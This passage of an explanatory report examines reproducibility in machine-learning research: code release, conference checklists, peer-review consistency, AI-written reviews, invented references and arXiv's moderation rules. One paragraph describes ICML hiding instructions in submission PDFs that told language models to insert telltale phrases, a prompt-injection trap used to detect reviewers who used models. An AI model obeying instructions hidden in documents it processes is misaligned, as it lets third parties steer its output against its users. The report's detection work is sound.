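| ICLR | April | 49% → 47% | 53% → 53% |
| CVPR | June | 43% → 39% | 46% → 44% |
| ICML | July | 41% → 39% | 44% → 44% |
| ICCV | October | 46% → 35% | 48% → 41% |
| NeurIPS | December | 47% → 36% | 51% → 49% |

The last figure for NeurIPS may be too high, since it implies much less overlap between training and test code than in any other year.

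Releases of training code fell most at the two conferences that took place last, so some of the decline may reflect late uploads. Many authors upload their code weeks or months after a conference. Hicsonmez and colleagues collected their citation counts in January 2026. If they downloaded the repositories at about the same time, authors at NeurIPS had only about a month to upload the code they had promised. Only a later count of the same papers could show how much of the decline this explains.

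Papers with code also had, on average, more than twice as many citations as papers without it. Hicsonmez and colleagues hope this will encourage authors to share code, but acknowledge that it is only a correlation. Well-known groups may be more likely to share code and to attract citations, and authors have more reason to tidy their code when they expect others to use the method.

### Checklists and code policies

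Several conferences have tried to improve documentation with checklists, on which authors state what their paper documents and shares. NeurIPS introduced the first of these in 2019. The following year, the NeurIPS code policy expected authors to submit code for accepted papers but did not require it. NeurIPS (2021) introduced a new version of the checklist and assured authors that answering "no" to some questions was not a reason for rejection. The 2022 guidelines gave proprietary code as an example of a reason for answering "no".

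The checklist is now part of the paper itself. Under the NeurIPS template for 2026, the conference rejects any paper without one before review. For each question, authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Two of the questions bear directly on reproducing the results:

- **Does the paper disclose everything needed to reproduce its main results?** Every submission must offer "some reasonable avenue for reproducibility". Releasing code is one, but a full description of the method or access to a hosted model can also be enough.
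- **Does the paper provide open access to the data and code?** Authors may answer no. Reviewers cannot reject a paper simply because it has no code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as it would be for a new open-source benchmark.

Reviewers see the answers and should take them into account, but they are not required to open any attached code. As a result, no one is responsible for testing instructions that an author claims are complete.

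Coakley and colleagues measured how fast the documentation of each of their seven items was rising at each of the five conferences, before and after the conference introduced a checklist (or, at ICLR, an optional statement). Of the 35 trends, 15 became steeper and 20 did not. If checklists had no effect, about half the trends would be expected to become steeper, so there is no sign that checklists sped up the rise in documentation. Code sharing at NeurIPS, for instance, rose by 5.0 percentage points a year before the checklist and 4.9 after it.

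Hardware was the exception, as the share of papers documenting it began to rise faster at all five conferences. At NeurIPS, the annual increase went from 0.8 percentage points to 11.7. This may be because naming a graphics card takes a few seconds and reveals nothing sensitive, unlike preparing and releasing code.

The test has weaknesses. If a checklist caused a single jump in documentation that then levelled off, the later trend could look flatter and wrongly suggest that the checklist had failed. Open data also had little room left to rise, and ICML had only two years of papers after its checklist began. Nine of the 35 trends concern items that the conference's form did not ask about, but excluding them does not change the overall result, since 12 of the remaining 26 became steeper.

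Other evidence suggests that recommending a practice without requiring it has little effect. *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Wolter and Veeramacheneni, 2025) examined the repositories linked from 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. NeurIPS specifically recommends including a licence and a list of required software, but the repositories from its papers were no more likely than the others to contain the list and were the least likely to contain a licence.

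Some venues do more than ask for code. Hicsonmez and colleagues mention that VLDB, a leading database conference, requires it, and that the journal *Image Processing On Line* ties each paper closely to its code.

### What goes wrong with released code

Hicsonmez and colleagues downloaded repositories for 2024 papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and found that 21 per cent contained neither training nor test code. Some of these belonged to datasets or tools that a language model had mistaken for the authors' own code. Others held only a short introductory file. Hicsonmez and colleagues say repositories that have announced "code coming soon" for over a year are easy to find. Reviewers sometimes give authors credit for promising code, although the paper is accepted or rejected long before anyone can tell whether the authors will release it.

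#### Missing software versions

Released code may not install. *Computational Reproducibility* (Blum and Schenkel, 2025) examined 151,759 GitHub repositories for computer-science papers, most of them on machine learning. Only 46.6 per cent contained any file from which a reader could rebuild the software environment, which is the other programs and libraries that the code relies on.

Many of these files were incomplete. The most common kind lists libraries for pip, Python's standard package installer. Of the 82,225 pip files, 42.9 per cent gave a version for every library, 31.8 per cent for some and 18.4 per cent for none. If a file gives no version for a library, pip installs the newest compatible one, which may not be the one the authors used.

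Authors often left out the versions that matter most. About 30 per cent of the entries for NumPy, the library that does much of the arithmetic in these programs, had no version. For certifi, 98.5 per cent of the entries had one, although certifi is a list of web security certificates that people should keep up to date. Probably few authors chose to fix certifi's version. It tends to appear in lists that a program generates, with version numbers, from everything on the author's computer. Someone writing a list by hand will remember NumPy but may not look up its version.

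Wolter and Veeramacheneni point out that a single command can generate a list of the software a program requires, but only 39.2 per cent of the ICML 2024 repositories they examined had one of the two usual files for such a list. While 95 per cent had an introductory file, only about half had a licence. Without a licence, GitHub's terms let other people view the code and copy it within the site, but not otherwise use it.

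These are counts of files, so they don't show how many programs would run. A skilled user can often work out missing versions from the paper's date, and coding agents can now do much of this work. But that means repairing the release, and the repaired environment may still differ from the original.

#### Code that contradicts the paper

Code can also run without errors but do something other than what the paper describes. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real cases from 72 papers, found through complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce results. In one case, the paper describes multiplying the values inside a network by one learned number and adding another. The code first squeezes both numbers into the range between 0 and 1, so the multiplication can shrink the values but never enlarge them, a restriction the paper does not mention.

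In 55 per cent of the cases, the code did something different from the paper. In the others, either the code had an important step that the paper left out, or the paper described a step missing from the code. About a quarter of the cases concerned the core algorithm and another quarter the loss function. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs and default settings that a user could change to match the paper. They suggest that discrepancies can arise innocently, because the person who writes the paper may not have written the code, authors simplify their descriptions, and the code may change after the paper is finished.

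The collection does not show how common such conflicts are, since it includes only cases that somebody noticed. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) gives a rate for bioinformatics, which uses software to study biological data. In 44 projects, an average of 22.4 per cent of the paper's descriptions did not match the code. Wang and colleagues used an AI agent to look for contradictions in the machine-learning papers they reproduced, and it reported 238. In one, the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, was ten times higher in the code than in the paper. Nobody has checked all 238 by hand, and their effect on the papers' scores is unknown.

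A contradiction of this kind undermines the paper's explanation more than its numbers. If the published score came from the released code, rerunning the code will reproduce it, but the paper describes a different method. Anyone who reimplements the method from the paper may then fail to get the same score and not know why.

Authors may also leave out the steps that raised the score. Hicsonmez and colleagues give two examples from their own experience: averaging a model's answers over several altered copies of each picture, and combining the answers of several models. They say authors sometimes use these tricks to reach the top of a leaderboard but barely mention them in the paper and leave them out of the public code.

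### Reasons for withholding code

Authors often say that they have had no time to tidy up the code or that the person who wrote it has left. Hicsonmez and colleagues accept neither excuse. They argue that if the code is a mess, the results may be too, and that a team that employs an intern for a few months should plan for the handover. That is fair, but untidy code is much better than none for checking a paper, and Wolter and Veeramacheneni, who want more testing and documentation, warn that heavy-handed demands might lead authors to withhold code altogether.

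Companies have a stronger reason to withhold code, because releasing it helps their competitors. Hicsonmez and colleagues reply that if the paper explains the method well enough for others to rebuild it, withholding the code gains the company only a little time, and if it doesn't, the paper has little scientific value. Coakley and colleagues agree that code reveals no further secrets when the description is good enough, but concede that releasing it would still make it easier for others to catch up.

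The dilemma is a good argument against publishing a partial explanation, but it oversimplifies the choice. A few months' lead may be very valuable in a fast-moving field, and a company's code may contain valuable engineering unrelated to the paper's claim. As a compromise, many companies release the weights and the code for running the model, sometimes under a restrictive licence.

Privacy is a good reason to withhold some data, such as medical records, and Coakley and colleagues think that sharing all data would be neither realistic nor desirable. But they say privacy concerns rarely apply to code. Privacy is harder to rule out as a concern for weights, because a model can memorise parts of its training data and might reveal them. For most of the 27 per cent of 2024 papers that used open data but did not share code, privacy can't justify withholding the code. Coakley and colleagues see these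 papers as the easiest place to improve, and want authors who do not share to explain why.

The risk of misuse mainly concerns weights and finished tools. Under the ethics code in the NeurIPS handbook, authors should release high-risk models with safeguards, such as limiting access to users who accept a code of conduct. They should also provide what outsiders need to examine a system, including its code, weights and hyperparameters. These aims can conflict, since anything that lets a stranger test a dangerous ability may also let the stranger use it. Giving a few reviewers controlled access would help with checking, but the substitution argument assumes that every reader can check.

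### Checking logs and scores instead

Hicsonmez and colleagues doubt that conferences will ever require code, so they propose two checks that don't need the full program. Both would take place during peer review. The conference would publish the outcome next to the paper, with a note on whether the software is available.

The first check uses logs, which most training software keeps automatically. Authors would submit them for each experiment that supports a main claim. The logs would include the size of the dataset, settings, hardware use, error at each stage of training and final scores. A reviewer would compare them with the paper and look for signs of bad practice, such as training on more data than the authors admit.

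Suppose a paper says that its model trained on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10. The log records 100 epochs, meaning complete passes through the data, and 60,000 training steps with 100 pictures each. The number of pictures in one pass is then

60,000 × 100 / 100 = 60,000

That is 10,000 too many, which is the size of the test set. The reviewer would have good reason to ask the authors whether they trained on the test pictures.

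The second check is whether the final score was calculated correctly. Authors would supply the model's answers, the correct answers and the scoring code, ideally in an online notebook that a reviewer can run without installing anything. The reviewer would run it, compare the score with the one in the paper and check that the authors had not left out difficult examples. This could also catch a wrong formula or a copying mistake.

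The time required seems manageable. Hicsonmez and colleagues asked five experienced reviewers to carry out the second check on two examples. The short script took about 5 minutes on average, and the longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. If one reviewer had checked one notebook for each of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025, the checks would have taken about 1,800 hours in total with short scripts and between 16,000 and 22,000 with long ones. Conferences could avoid most of this work by checking only papers they were about to accept, although Hicsonmez and colleagues want the result to count towards the acceptance decision.

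The trial measured how long the check takes. It did not test whether reviewers find mistakes, and with only five people and two notebooks it was too small to settle that. A conference could test this before adopting the scheme by planting known errors in some of the notebooks.

Even a careful reviewer could miss forged answers and data leakage. Hicsonmez and colleagues admit that logs also might not reveal a program that simply looks up the correct answers. Authors would also choose which logs to submit, so a team could hand in only the log of its best run. To prevent this, a conference would have to ask for the logs of every run, and it would have no simple way to check that it had received them all.

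Hicsonmez and colleagues also discuss a more thorough system where authors would upload their code, data and models to a secure independent server. The server would run them and report the scores, and a language model would search the code for signs of cheating. This could test the actual program while protecting trade secrets, but they think it would be too expensive and complicated to run in the near future.

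## What peer review checks

Conference reviewers judge whether the evidence in a paper supports its claims, but they usually trust that the reported results are accurate. They check whether the comparisons in the results table are fair and whether the conclusion follows. No major machine-learning conference requires them to rerun an experiment, so a paper can pass review even if only its authors have ever obtained its results.

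### From submission to decision

ICML's 2026 review process is a typical example. The dates come from ICML's instructions to reviewers, and most of the figures come from *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of the process carried out with the organisers.

1. Authors submitted 24,661 papers by 28 January. Reviewers looked through the abstracts and "bid" on papers that interested them and that they were qualified to judge, and the organisers used these bids to match papers with people. Some of the 17,886 reviewers were authors whom the conference required to review in return for submitting.
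2. Reviewers had four weeks, until 12 March, to read their papers and write their reviews. Papers in the main track got nearly four reviews each.
3. Each reviewer rated the paper from 1 to 4 for soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and recommended acceptance or rejection on a scale from 1 to 6. Reviewers also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.
4. From 24 March, authors could reply to each review, the reviewer could follow up, and the authors could answer once more. Each message could have up to 5,000 characters.
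5. The reviewers then discussed the paper with its area chair, out of the authors' sight. The area chair recommended a decision, and more senior organisers went over borderline cases. On 30 April, ICML accepted 6,552 papers, or 26.6 per cent. This total includes position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results.

At NeurIPS, area chairs also write to the authors before the authors reply. According to the NeurIPS handbook, when a paper is undecided, the area chair should tell its authors which questions matter most, such as those about a missing baseline or a faulty proof. If the authors answer all of these successfully, the area chair should be ready to accept the paper.

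### What reviewers can and cannot see

ICML asks reviewers to consider whether the proofs are correct, whether the experiments test the hypotheses, and whether the claims follow from the results. Reviewers must read the main text but may skip the appendices and any attached code. For papers that consist mainly of proofs, NeurIPS expects reviewers to check enough of the core argument to be confident in the result, but not every line. NeurIPS reviewers may also skip the code. The conference warns them that nobody has vetted it for security, and advises anyone who runs it to use an isolated machine.

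Reviewers' confidence ratings suggest how carefully they check papers. The average rating at ICML in 2026 was about 3.6, on a scale where 3 means the reviewer is fairly confident but did not carefully check the mathematics or other details, and 4 means the reviewer is confident but not certain.

In the earlier invented example, a paper's gain of 1.4 points came from a single lucky run. A good reviewer would ask for more runs, and the claim would fail before publication once the authors reported the average. A reviewer could also object that the baseline was old or poorly tuned, if the paper described the tuning. But a reviewer who reads only the paper can't see data leakage in the data-preparation code or know whether the authors really carried out the extra runs.

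There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers catch errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a deliberately inserted flaw, though a different flaw might have been easier to spot. Schaeffer and colleagues say that finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters usually takes much longer than the few weeks a reviewer has, and they list award-winning papers that other researchers later disputed.

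### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reviews a paper. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers picked about a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second experiment in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*.

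| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share with different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share expected by chance | 38.7% | 35.1% |

The last row shows what would happen if the committees drew lots. If each accepts a share *a* of the papers at random, the chance that the first accepts a paper and the second rejects it is *a*(1 − *a*). The reverse is equally likely, so the chance of different decisions is 2*a*(1 − *a*). In 2021, the committees accepted 22.7 per cent of the papers on average, which gives

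2 × 0.227 × 0.773 ≈ 0.351

The real committees disagreed about a third less often than this in both years.

In 2021, the two committees disagreed on 23 per cent of papers, and most of their agreement was about papers that both turned down. They accepted 206 and 195 papers, with only 99 on both lists, so each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. Random choice would have put about 46 papers on both lists, roughly half as many. The committees agreed less about the top papers. One chose 29 papers for the conference's special presentations and the other chose 25, and they had only three in common.

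Some of the disagreement in 2021 may have arisen because some authors did not reply to both committees. Beygelzimer and colleagues found 50 papers whose authors had replied only to the committee that gave the higher scores, which probably hurt their chances with the other committee.

### Agreement and correctness

Two committees can both believe a paper's results and still reach different decisions because they differ over whether the results are interesting enough. The organisers asked area chairs and their seniors about the 203 papers from 2021 that the committees had decided differently, and got answers about 99. In 48 per cent of the responses, the chairs called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. Sometimes, though, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as a wrong proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work. The organisers rejected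 four papers that one committee had accepted, because of what they considered a fatal flaw. With a single committee, some of these papers might well have appeared at the conference.

Agreement between reviewers does not prove that they are correct. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees would agree perfectly if both chose papers by the number of references. This is a problem for proposals to replace human reviewers with language models on the grounds that the models are more consistent. *APRES* (2026) reports that committees of language models can disagree much less than the NeurIPS committees did. But models with similar training may miss the same errors, so their ability to find real errors needs to be tested separately.

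Cortes and Lawrence also found that, among the accepted 2014 papers, reviewers' scores had no detectable relation to citations seven years later. Among the rejected papers, many of which later appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores were cited more. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones. However, citations measure a paper's influence rather than its correctness.

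Discussion makes reviewers' scores more alike but may not bring them closer to the right answer. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) studied public ICLR ratings in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. In 2025, reviewers raised 30 per cent of their ratings after the first round and lowered 1.5 per cent. The correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical rankings. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, where two separate committees scored the same papers, the correlation between the committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 afterwards.

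Arbuzov and colleagues simulated the same pattern of score changes without giving the simulated reviewers any new information. Agreement went up, but fewer of the best papers were accepted. Real authors do supply new information, and the scores alone can't show how often it corrected a reviewer's mistake.

### Has review become more random?

The 2021 result was close to the 2014 result, although NeurIPS had grown more than fivefold in between. NeurIPS has not published a third experiment of this kind, so later estimates rely on statistical models of public scores. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) fitted such a model to ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 and found no significant trend. When Huang simulated two three-reviewer committees, they disagreed about as often as the real committees did in 2021.

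Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers have come to agree less in their first-round ratings, which they give before authors reply. In their model, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell every year, from 0.27 for ICLR 2023 to 0.19 for ICLR 2027, while the number of reviewed papers rose from 4,833 to 40,458. If ICLR decided by these ratings alone and then repeated the process with new reviewers, 56 per cent of the accepted papers would have been accepted again in 2023, but only 47 per cent in 2027. Random selection would give 32 per cent.

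Careless reviewing does not seem to be the main cause. Between 2023 and 2025, reviewers of the same paper disagreed by about as much as before, but fewer papers stood out. By 2025, six in ten ratings were just above or just below the acceptance threshold, where a small difference of opinion decides the outcome. Most of the further drop in 2027 came from ICLR's move to a coarser rating scale and from papers having about three reviews each instead of four.

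These findings are compatible with Huang's, since discussion may hide the decline in first impressions. Arbuzov and colleagues also found no trend in final ratings up to 2025. They define quality as what independent reviewers would agree on, so their model can't show whether more false results are passing review.

Hiring more reviewers would be expensive and wouldn't help much. At three hours per review, the first round of reviewing for ICLR 2027 took an estimated 188 working years. Going back to the 2026 number of reviews per paper would add roughly 50 working years, but the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32 per cent would rise only from 58.5 to 60.8 per cent.

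### AI-written reviews

Many reviewers now use language models for some of this work. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) reported an analysis that classed 21 per cent of the reviews for ICLR 2026 as entirely AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. The figures come from a company that sells detection software, and such software can misclassify a person's review as AI-generated if the reviewer used a model to polish the wording.

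ICLR (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had classed as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged the quality of those reviews, because ICLR did not want to punish people who had used a model to help write up a sound judgement of their own.

In 2026, ICML tried two policies on reviewers' use of language models. The strict policy banned it. The permissive one let reviewers use models to understand the paper and polish their reviews, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. To catch people who broke the strict policy, ICML hid instructions in each PDF telling language models to include two unusual phrases in their output. ICML caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their submissions.

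That trap caught only reviewers who uploaded the PDF to a language model and left the phrases in their reviews. In a voluntary, anonymous survey that excluded those already caught, 22.5 per cent of reviewers under the strict policy admitted using a language model, and 36.5 per cent under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. A commercial detector classified only about half of the reviews for papers under the strict policy as human-written.

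Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised trial, in which they assigned 1,686 of the papers whose authors accepted either policy to the strict one. ICML accepted 27.0 per cent of these and 26.5 per cent of the rest, and the average scores were almost identical. The choice of rule therefore made little difference to decisions, but the trial doesn't establish that AI-written reviews are as good as human ones, because many reviewers in both groups used language models anyway. Area chairs rated the quality of the reviews, but nobody tested whether the reviews identified real errors.

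If a language model reads the paper and writes the verdict, the conference still has a named person responsible for the review, but that person may not have examined the work. Language models could also improve review. Kim and colleagues mention that in the experiment with the inserted flaw, GPT-4, a 2023 model, could identify certain flaws that almost all the human reviewers missed.

### Invented references

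Language models have also created an error that is unusually easy to prove, a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. ICLR found that many submissions for 2026 had at least one such reference or badly wrong details about a real one. It checked all submissions in three steps:

1. A program extracted the references and looked for them in bibliographic databases and on the web.
2. Area chairs reviewed the suspicious ones, since the program raised many false alarms, for example over titles that authors had translated into English.
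3. The programme chairs, who run the whole review, checked every remaining case by hand.

ICLR rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and let authors appeal. It rejected 779 submissions in total for breaking its rules but did not report how many of those were for invented references. Under its 2026 rules, NeurIPS also treats invented citations as a violation of its code of conduct and holds authors responsible for everything a model writes for them.

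An invented reference shows that the authors failed to check their own text, though it doesn't make the experiments false. ICLR's procedure is also a useful model for other checks. Software searched every paper, which no reviewer had time to do, and people made the final decision. Invented results are far harder to detect because no database lists the experiments that took place.

### The case for peer review

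The best argument for peer review is that it gives authors a strong reason to answer criticism before their paper is published. Authors can ignore a preprint reader who asks for a missing baseline, but if they ignore the same request from an area chair, their paper may be rejected. Because authors know this, many will run the obvious comparisons and disclose the obvious limitations before they submit. This benefit would not show up in an experiment that compares two committees, because both would receive the improved paper.

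It is hard to measure how much peer review improves papers. The NeurIPS survey *How do Authors’ Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors’ Perceptions* found that about half of authors changed their opinion of their own paper after reading the first reviews. More than 30 per cent of all authors had a higher opinion of it afterwards, so the reviews did more than expose faults. These changes of opinion do not show that the experiments improved.

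Peer review also helps unknown authors get read. A preprint from a famous laboratory will find readers within hours, while one from a student at an obscure university may find none. A conference assigns several people to read each paper that passes its initial checks, and asks them not to find out who wrote it. They may read hastily, and the decision may depend partly on luck, but people without a reputation would probably do worse if their papers had to attract readers on their own.

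Growth in submissions is putting this benefit at risk. ICLR listed opportunities for newcomers among the aims of its submission limits for 2027, along with better work and careful use of reviewers' time. Nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions, and authors may submit only one paper without a co-author who is qualified to review, which in practice means someone who has already published at a major conference or journal. A beginner can still submit to ICLR, but only one paper a year unless an established researcher is a co-author.

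### Journals and public comments

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a year-round journal, asks reviewers mainly whether the evidence supports the claims and leaves readers to decide how important the work is. This should avoid many of the disputes over significance that make conference decisions so variable. According to Kim and colleagues, the journal has also used language models to look for flaws in submissions. But TMLR's reviewers still depend largely on what authors report, so they won't necessarily find data leakage in the code just because they are asked a narrower question.

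The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* goes further, according to Hicsonmez and colleagues. It offers badges for papers with open code, open data or an independent reproduction, and has a separate track for reports by researchers who have reproduced one of the journal's earlier papers. Researchers who publish these reports get credit for work that conference reviewers have neither the time nor much incentive to do.

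ICLR also lets anyone comment on submissions through OpenReview, its reviewing website, which can bring in experts the organisers didn't think to invite. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that these comments are not very visible and carry little weight. They describe a 2025 submission on which Schaeffer had posted a comment alleging that the authors had deliberately left out contrary evidence. The area chair recommended rejection, but more senior organisers overruled the decision and selected the paper for special recognition. This is one side's account, and the organisers may have had good reasons. Even so, no one has to investigate a public comment, and authors whose paper has already been accepted have little to lose by not replying.

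## Preprint servers

arXiv usually puts a paper online within a day or two, whereas NeurIPS takes twenty weeks to decide on one. The server grew out of an email list that the physicist Joanne Cohn was using in 1989 to send unpublished manuscripts to fellow string theorists. Another physicist, Paul Ginsparg, automated the job in 1991 (Physics Today, 2026). By 12 March 2026, researchers had submitted 2,980,812 papers in physics, mathematics, computer science, statistics and several other subjects, according to arXiv's *Monthly Submissions* page. Some authors also post papers that a journal has already accepted, so a paper on arXiv may already have been peer-reviewed.

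### From upload to announcement

1. A newcomer needs an endorsement for the subject area, usually from an established arXiv author in the field. Endorsers must have written a certain number of papers in that area, posted between three months and five years earlier. arXiv expects them to know the newcomer or look at the paper, but not to check whether it is correct.
2. The author uploads the paper and proposes a category, such as cs.LG for machine learning or cs.AI for artificial intelligence.
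3. A volunteer moderator looks at the paper before it becomes public, and can accept it, move it to another category, put it on hold or decline it.
4. arXiv announces new papers at 20:00 US Eastern time, from Sunday to Thursday. Only then does a paper receive its permanent identifier.
5. Authors can later post new versions, which arXiv numbers and dates. After the fifth version, they may post only one replacement a week.

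Under the timetable in *Availability of submissions*, a paper submitted just before 14:00 on a Tuesday can be online six hours later, while one submitted just after 14:00 on a Friday waits 78 hours, until Monday evening.

A moderator's hold can delay a paper's appearance on arXiv by weeks. Among about 64,000 papers posted between 2015 and 2026, the median delay between submission and announcement was one working day in both machine learning (cs.LG) and artificial intelligence (cs.AI), and nine in ten papers in those categories appeared within two working days. In Computers and Society, the category for much of the work on AI's social effects, one paper in ten took 21 working days or more, probably because moderators spend longer deciding where a paper belongs.

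### What moderators check

Moderators hold the highest degree in their field, normally a doctorate. They check that a submission is complete research in proper scholarly form, belongs in its category, and would interest researchers in the field. They can decline course projects, research proposals, and papers that lack originality or significance, contain plagiarised or falsified material, or need major revision.

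arXiv states that this is not peer review. Moderators don't have to work through the proofs or judge whether the experiments support the conclusion, and they give authors no feedback. The earlier invented paper, with its advantage of 1.4 points from one lucky run, would have no trouble getting through. It has a method, a results table and references, and nothing about it looks unscholarly.

Moderators may decline a paper as insignificant but do not check whether it is correct, which is almost the reverse of what *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks of its reviewers. They presumably apply the significance rule only to papers that almost anyone in the field would dismiss, but the rule has become more important as the number of papers has grown.

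arXiv could not review its papers even if it wanted to. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026. A single three-hour review of each would have taken about 121,000 hours, or a month's full-time work for some 750 people. arXiv has nearly 30 staff.

### Who runs arXiv and who pays

Cornell University hosted arXiv from 2001 until 1 July 2026, when it became an independent nonprofit, arXiv, Inc. Cornell and the Simons Foundation, which funds research in mathematics and science, set up the new organisation and appointed its first board. Penelope Lewis became chief executive in August.

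Money was one reason for the move. arXiv spent about $6.7 million in the 2025 financial year and ran a deficit of $297,000. Cornell Tech, the university's engineering campus in New York, had been covering the deficits and could no longer afford to. Greg Morrisett, its dean, told Physics Today that some organisations abroad were also reluctant to send money for arXiv to an American university.

In September, arXiv's Kat Boboris (2026) announced $17.2 million from Simons Foundation International, the trading company XTX Markets and the Siegel Family Endowment. Spread over three to five years, this is $3.4 million to $5.7 million a year, less than arXiv spent in 2025. Universities, libraries and other donors also make voluntary contributions. Reading and posting are free, and the site carries no advertisements.

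With around 24,000 submissions a month, arXiv's annual budget of $6.7 million comes to roughly $23 per submission. Its costs are this low because its moderators are unpaid, but that also means it cannot simply buy more of their time when submissions rise.

### What machine learning gets from arXiv

arXiv gives researchers a public date for their work without waiting for a conference. The economics blogger paulgp notes that arXiv dates every version separately, which helps to settle who was first. Readers still have to look at the right version. If a claim first appears in version 3, the date of version 1 does not establish priority for it. The identifier can mislead too, since arXiv assigns it in the month of announcement and will not back-date it. A paper submitted on the last day of October may therefore carry a November number.

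Machine-learning researchers adopted arXiv early. In *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*, Charles Sutton and Linan Gong (2017) found arXiv copies of 23 per cent of that year's papers from the most selective computer-science conferences, up from 1 per cent in 2007. In machine learning, the share was over 60 per cent. Across computer science, only 56 per cent of the papers with copies had gone online before or during peer review, so not all the copies were preprints in the strict sense. If that proportion also held in machine learning, about a third of its conference papers were public before reviewers had decided on them. The share is very likely higher today.

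#### Anonymous review

Many reviewers look for the preprint of a paper they are reviewing, although NeurIPS tells them not to. For *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv* (2022), Charvi Rastogi, Ivan Stelmakh and colleagues surveyed reviewers at ICML 2021 and at a conference on economics and computation. More than a third said they had searched online for a paper they were reviewing. Others may have searched without admitting it, and some will have come across a preprint by accident.

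Preprints can reveal authors' names to reviewers, which could help famous authors at the expense of unknown ones. In *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance* (2023), Yanai Elazar, Jiayao Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect among ICLR submissions from 2018 to 2022. Because authors may post their best papers early, and good papers are more likely to be accepted anyway, they used later citations to correct for quality. They found that early posting had at most a small effect on acceptance, and that this effect did not differ significantly between well-known authors and others.

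That is reassuring, but the correction works only if early posting does not itself bring citations, and it may well do so. *Citation Count Analysis for Papers with Preprints* (Feldman, Lo and Ammar, 2018) compared conference papers posted to arXiv before acceptance with papers posted afterwards. The early ones had 65 per cent more citations in the following year, after adjustments for the authors' standing, the conference and the time the paper had been online. Feldman and colleagues say this is not evidence that early posting caused the difference, since authors may hurry to post the work they are proudest of. But if even part of the difference comes from early posting, the ICLR study will have corrected too much and understated the advantage in acceptance.

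### How arXiv came to filter more

Monthly submissions rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, or about 10 per cent a year. They then grew by about 40 per cent a year, reaching 40,363 in September 2026. That month's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, about one for every four or five papers.

Growth is very uneven across subjects. Submissions to cs.AI rose more than sixfold in the two years, according to the cell biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026). Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, gives the sixfold rise for computer science as a whole, but that can hardly be right, because computer science is the largest subject on arXiv and a sixfold rise there would have far more than doubled the total. In economics, paulgp found that annual growth had increased only from 14 to 19 per cent.

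arXiv responded with a series of rules:

| Date | Rule | Who has to judge the paper or author |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Review and position papers in computer science need prior acceptance | Reviewers at a journal or conference |
| January 2026 | An academic email address alone no longer qualifies a newcomer | An established author in the field |
| May 2026 | Unchecked AI output leads to a one-year ban | A moderator and a section chair |
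| October 2026 | Two submissions a month, with at most three active at once | The submitter, who must choose which papers to send |

*Attention Authors* (2025) requires papers that survey a field or argue for a position to have passed peer review at a journal or conference before arXiv's computer-science section will consider them. Authors have to supply proof, and arXiv will probably reject a paper without it. The Decoder reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than an "annotated bibliography". Language models can write such papers easily because the papers need no new results. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules.

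Position papers must now be accepted by a venue before they can be posted in arXiv's computer-science section, which reverses the usual order. Someone who submitted one to ICML in January 2026 could not post it there until the conference accepted it on 30 April, unless another venue had accepted it first. By then its arguments might be out of date, and the preprint no longer establishes who made them first.

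The January rule screens submitters rather than papers. Previously, an email address from a university or research institute was enough for a first submission. Now a newcomer must also have co-authored a paper already on arXiv, or else find a personal endorser. Ralph Wijers, who chaired arXiv's editorial advisory council at the time, called the rule a response to a rising number of fraudulent submissions, according to the blog nicola-kim-jones (2026). A student in an established group will easily find an endorser, but somebody working alone will find it much harder, however good the paper. An endorsement is also little evidence that the paper is accurate.

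The threshold for a ban is higher. According to CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, says it requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Examples are references to papers that don't exist and leftover notes from the model, such as a reminder to fill in the real numbers. The news aggregator Particle News reports that a moderator must document the evidence and a section chair must confirm it, that authors can appeal, and that after the ban they may post only papers that have passed peer review. This rule catches careless authors, but someone who invents a results table and checks the references will leave no such evidence.

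arXiv also announced in November 2025 that submissions would need an English version, partly because moderators cannot judge papers in languages they can't read. The announcement drew more than 45 opposing comments within several weeks, which arXiv's administrators told Physics Today was a record.

### The dispute over the monthly limit

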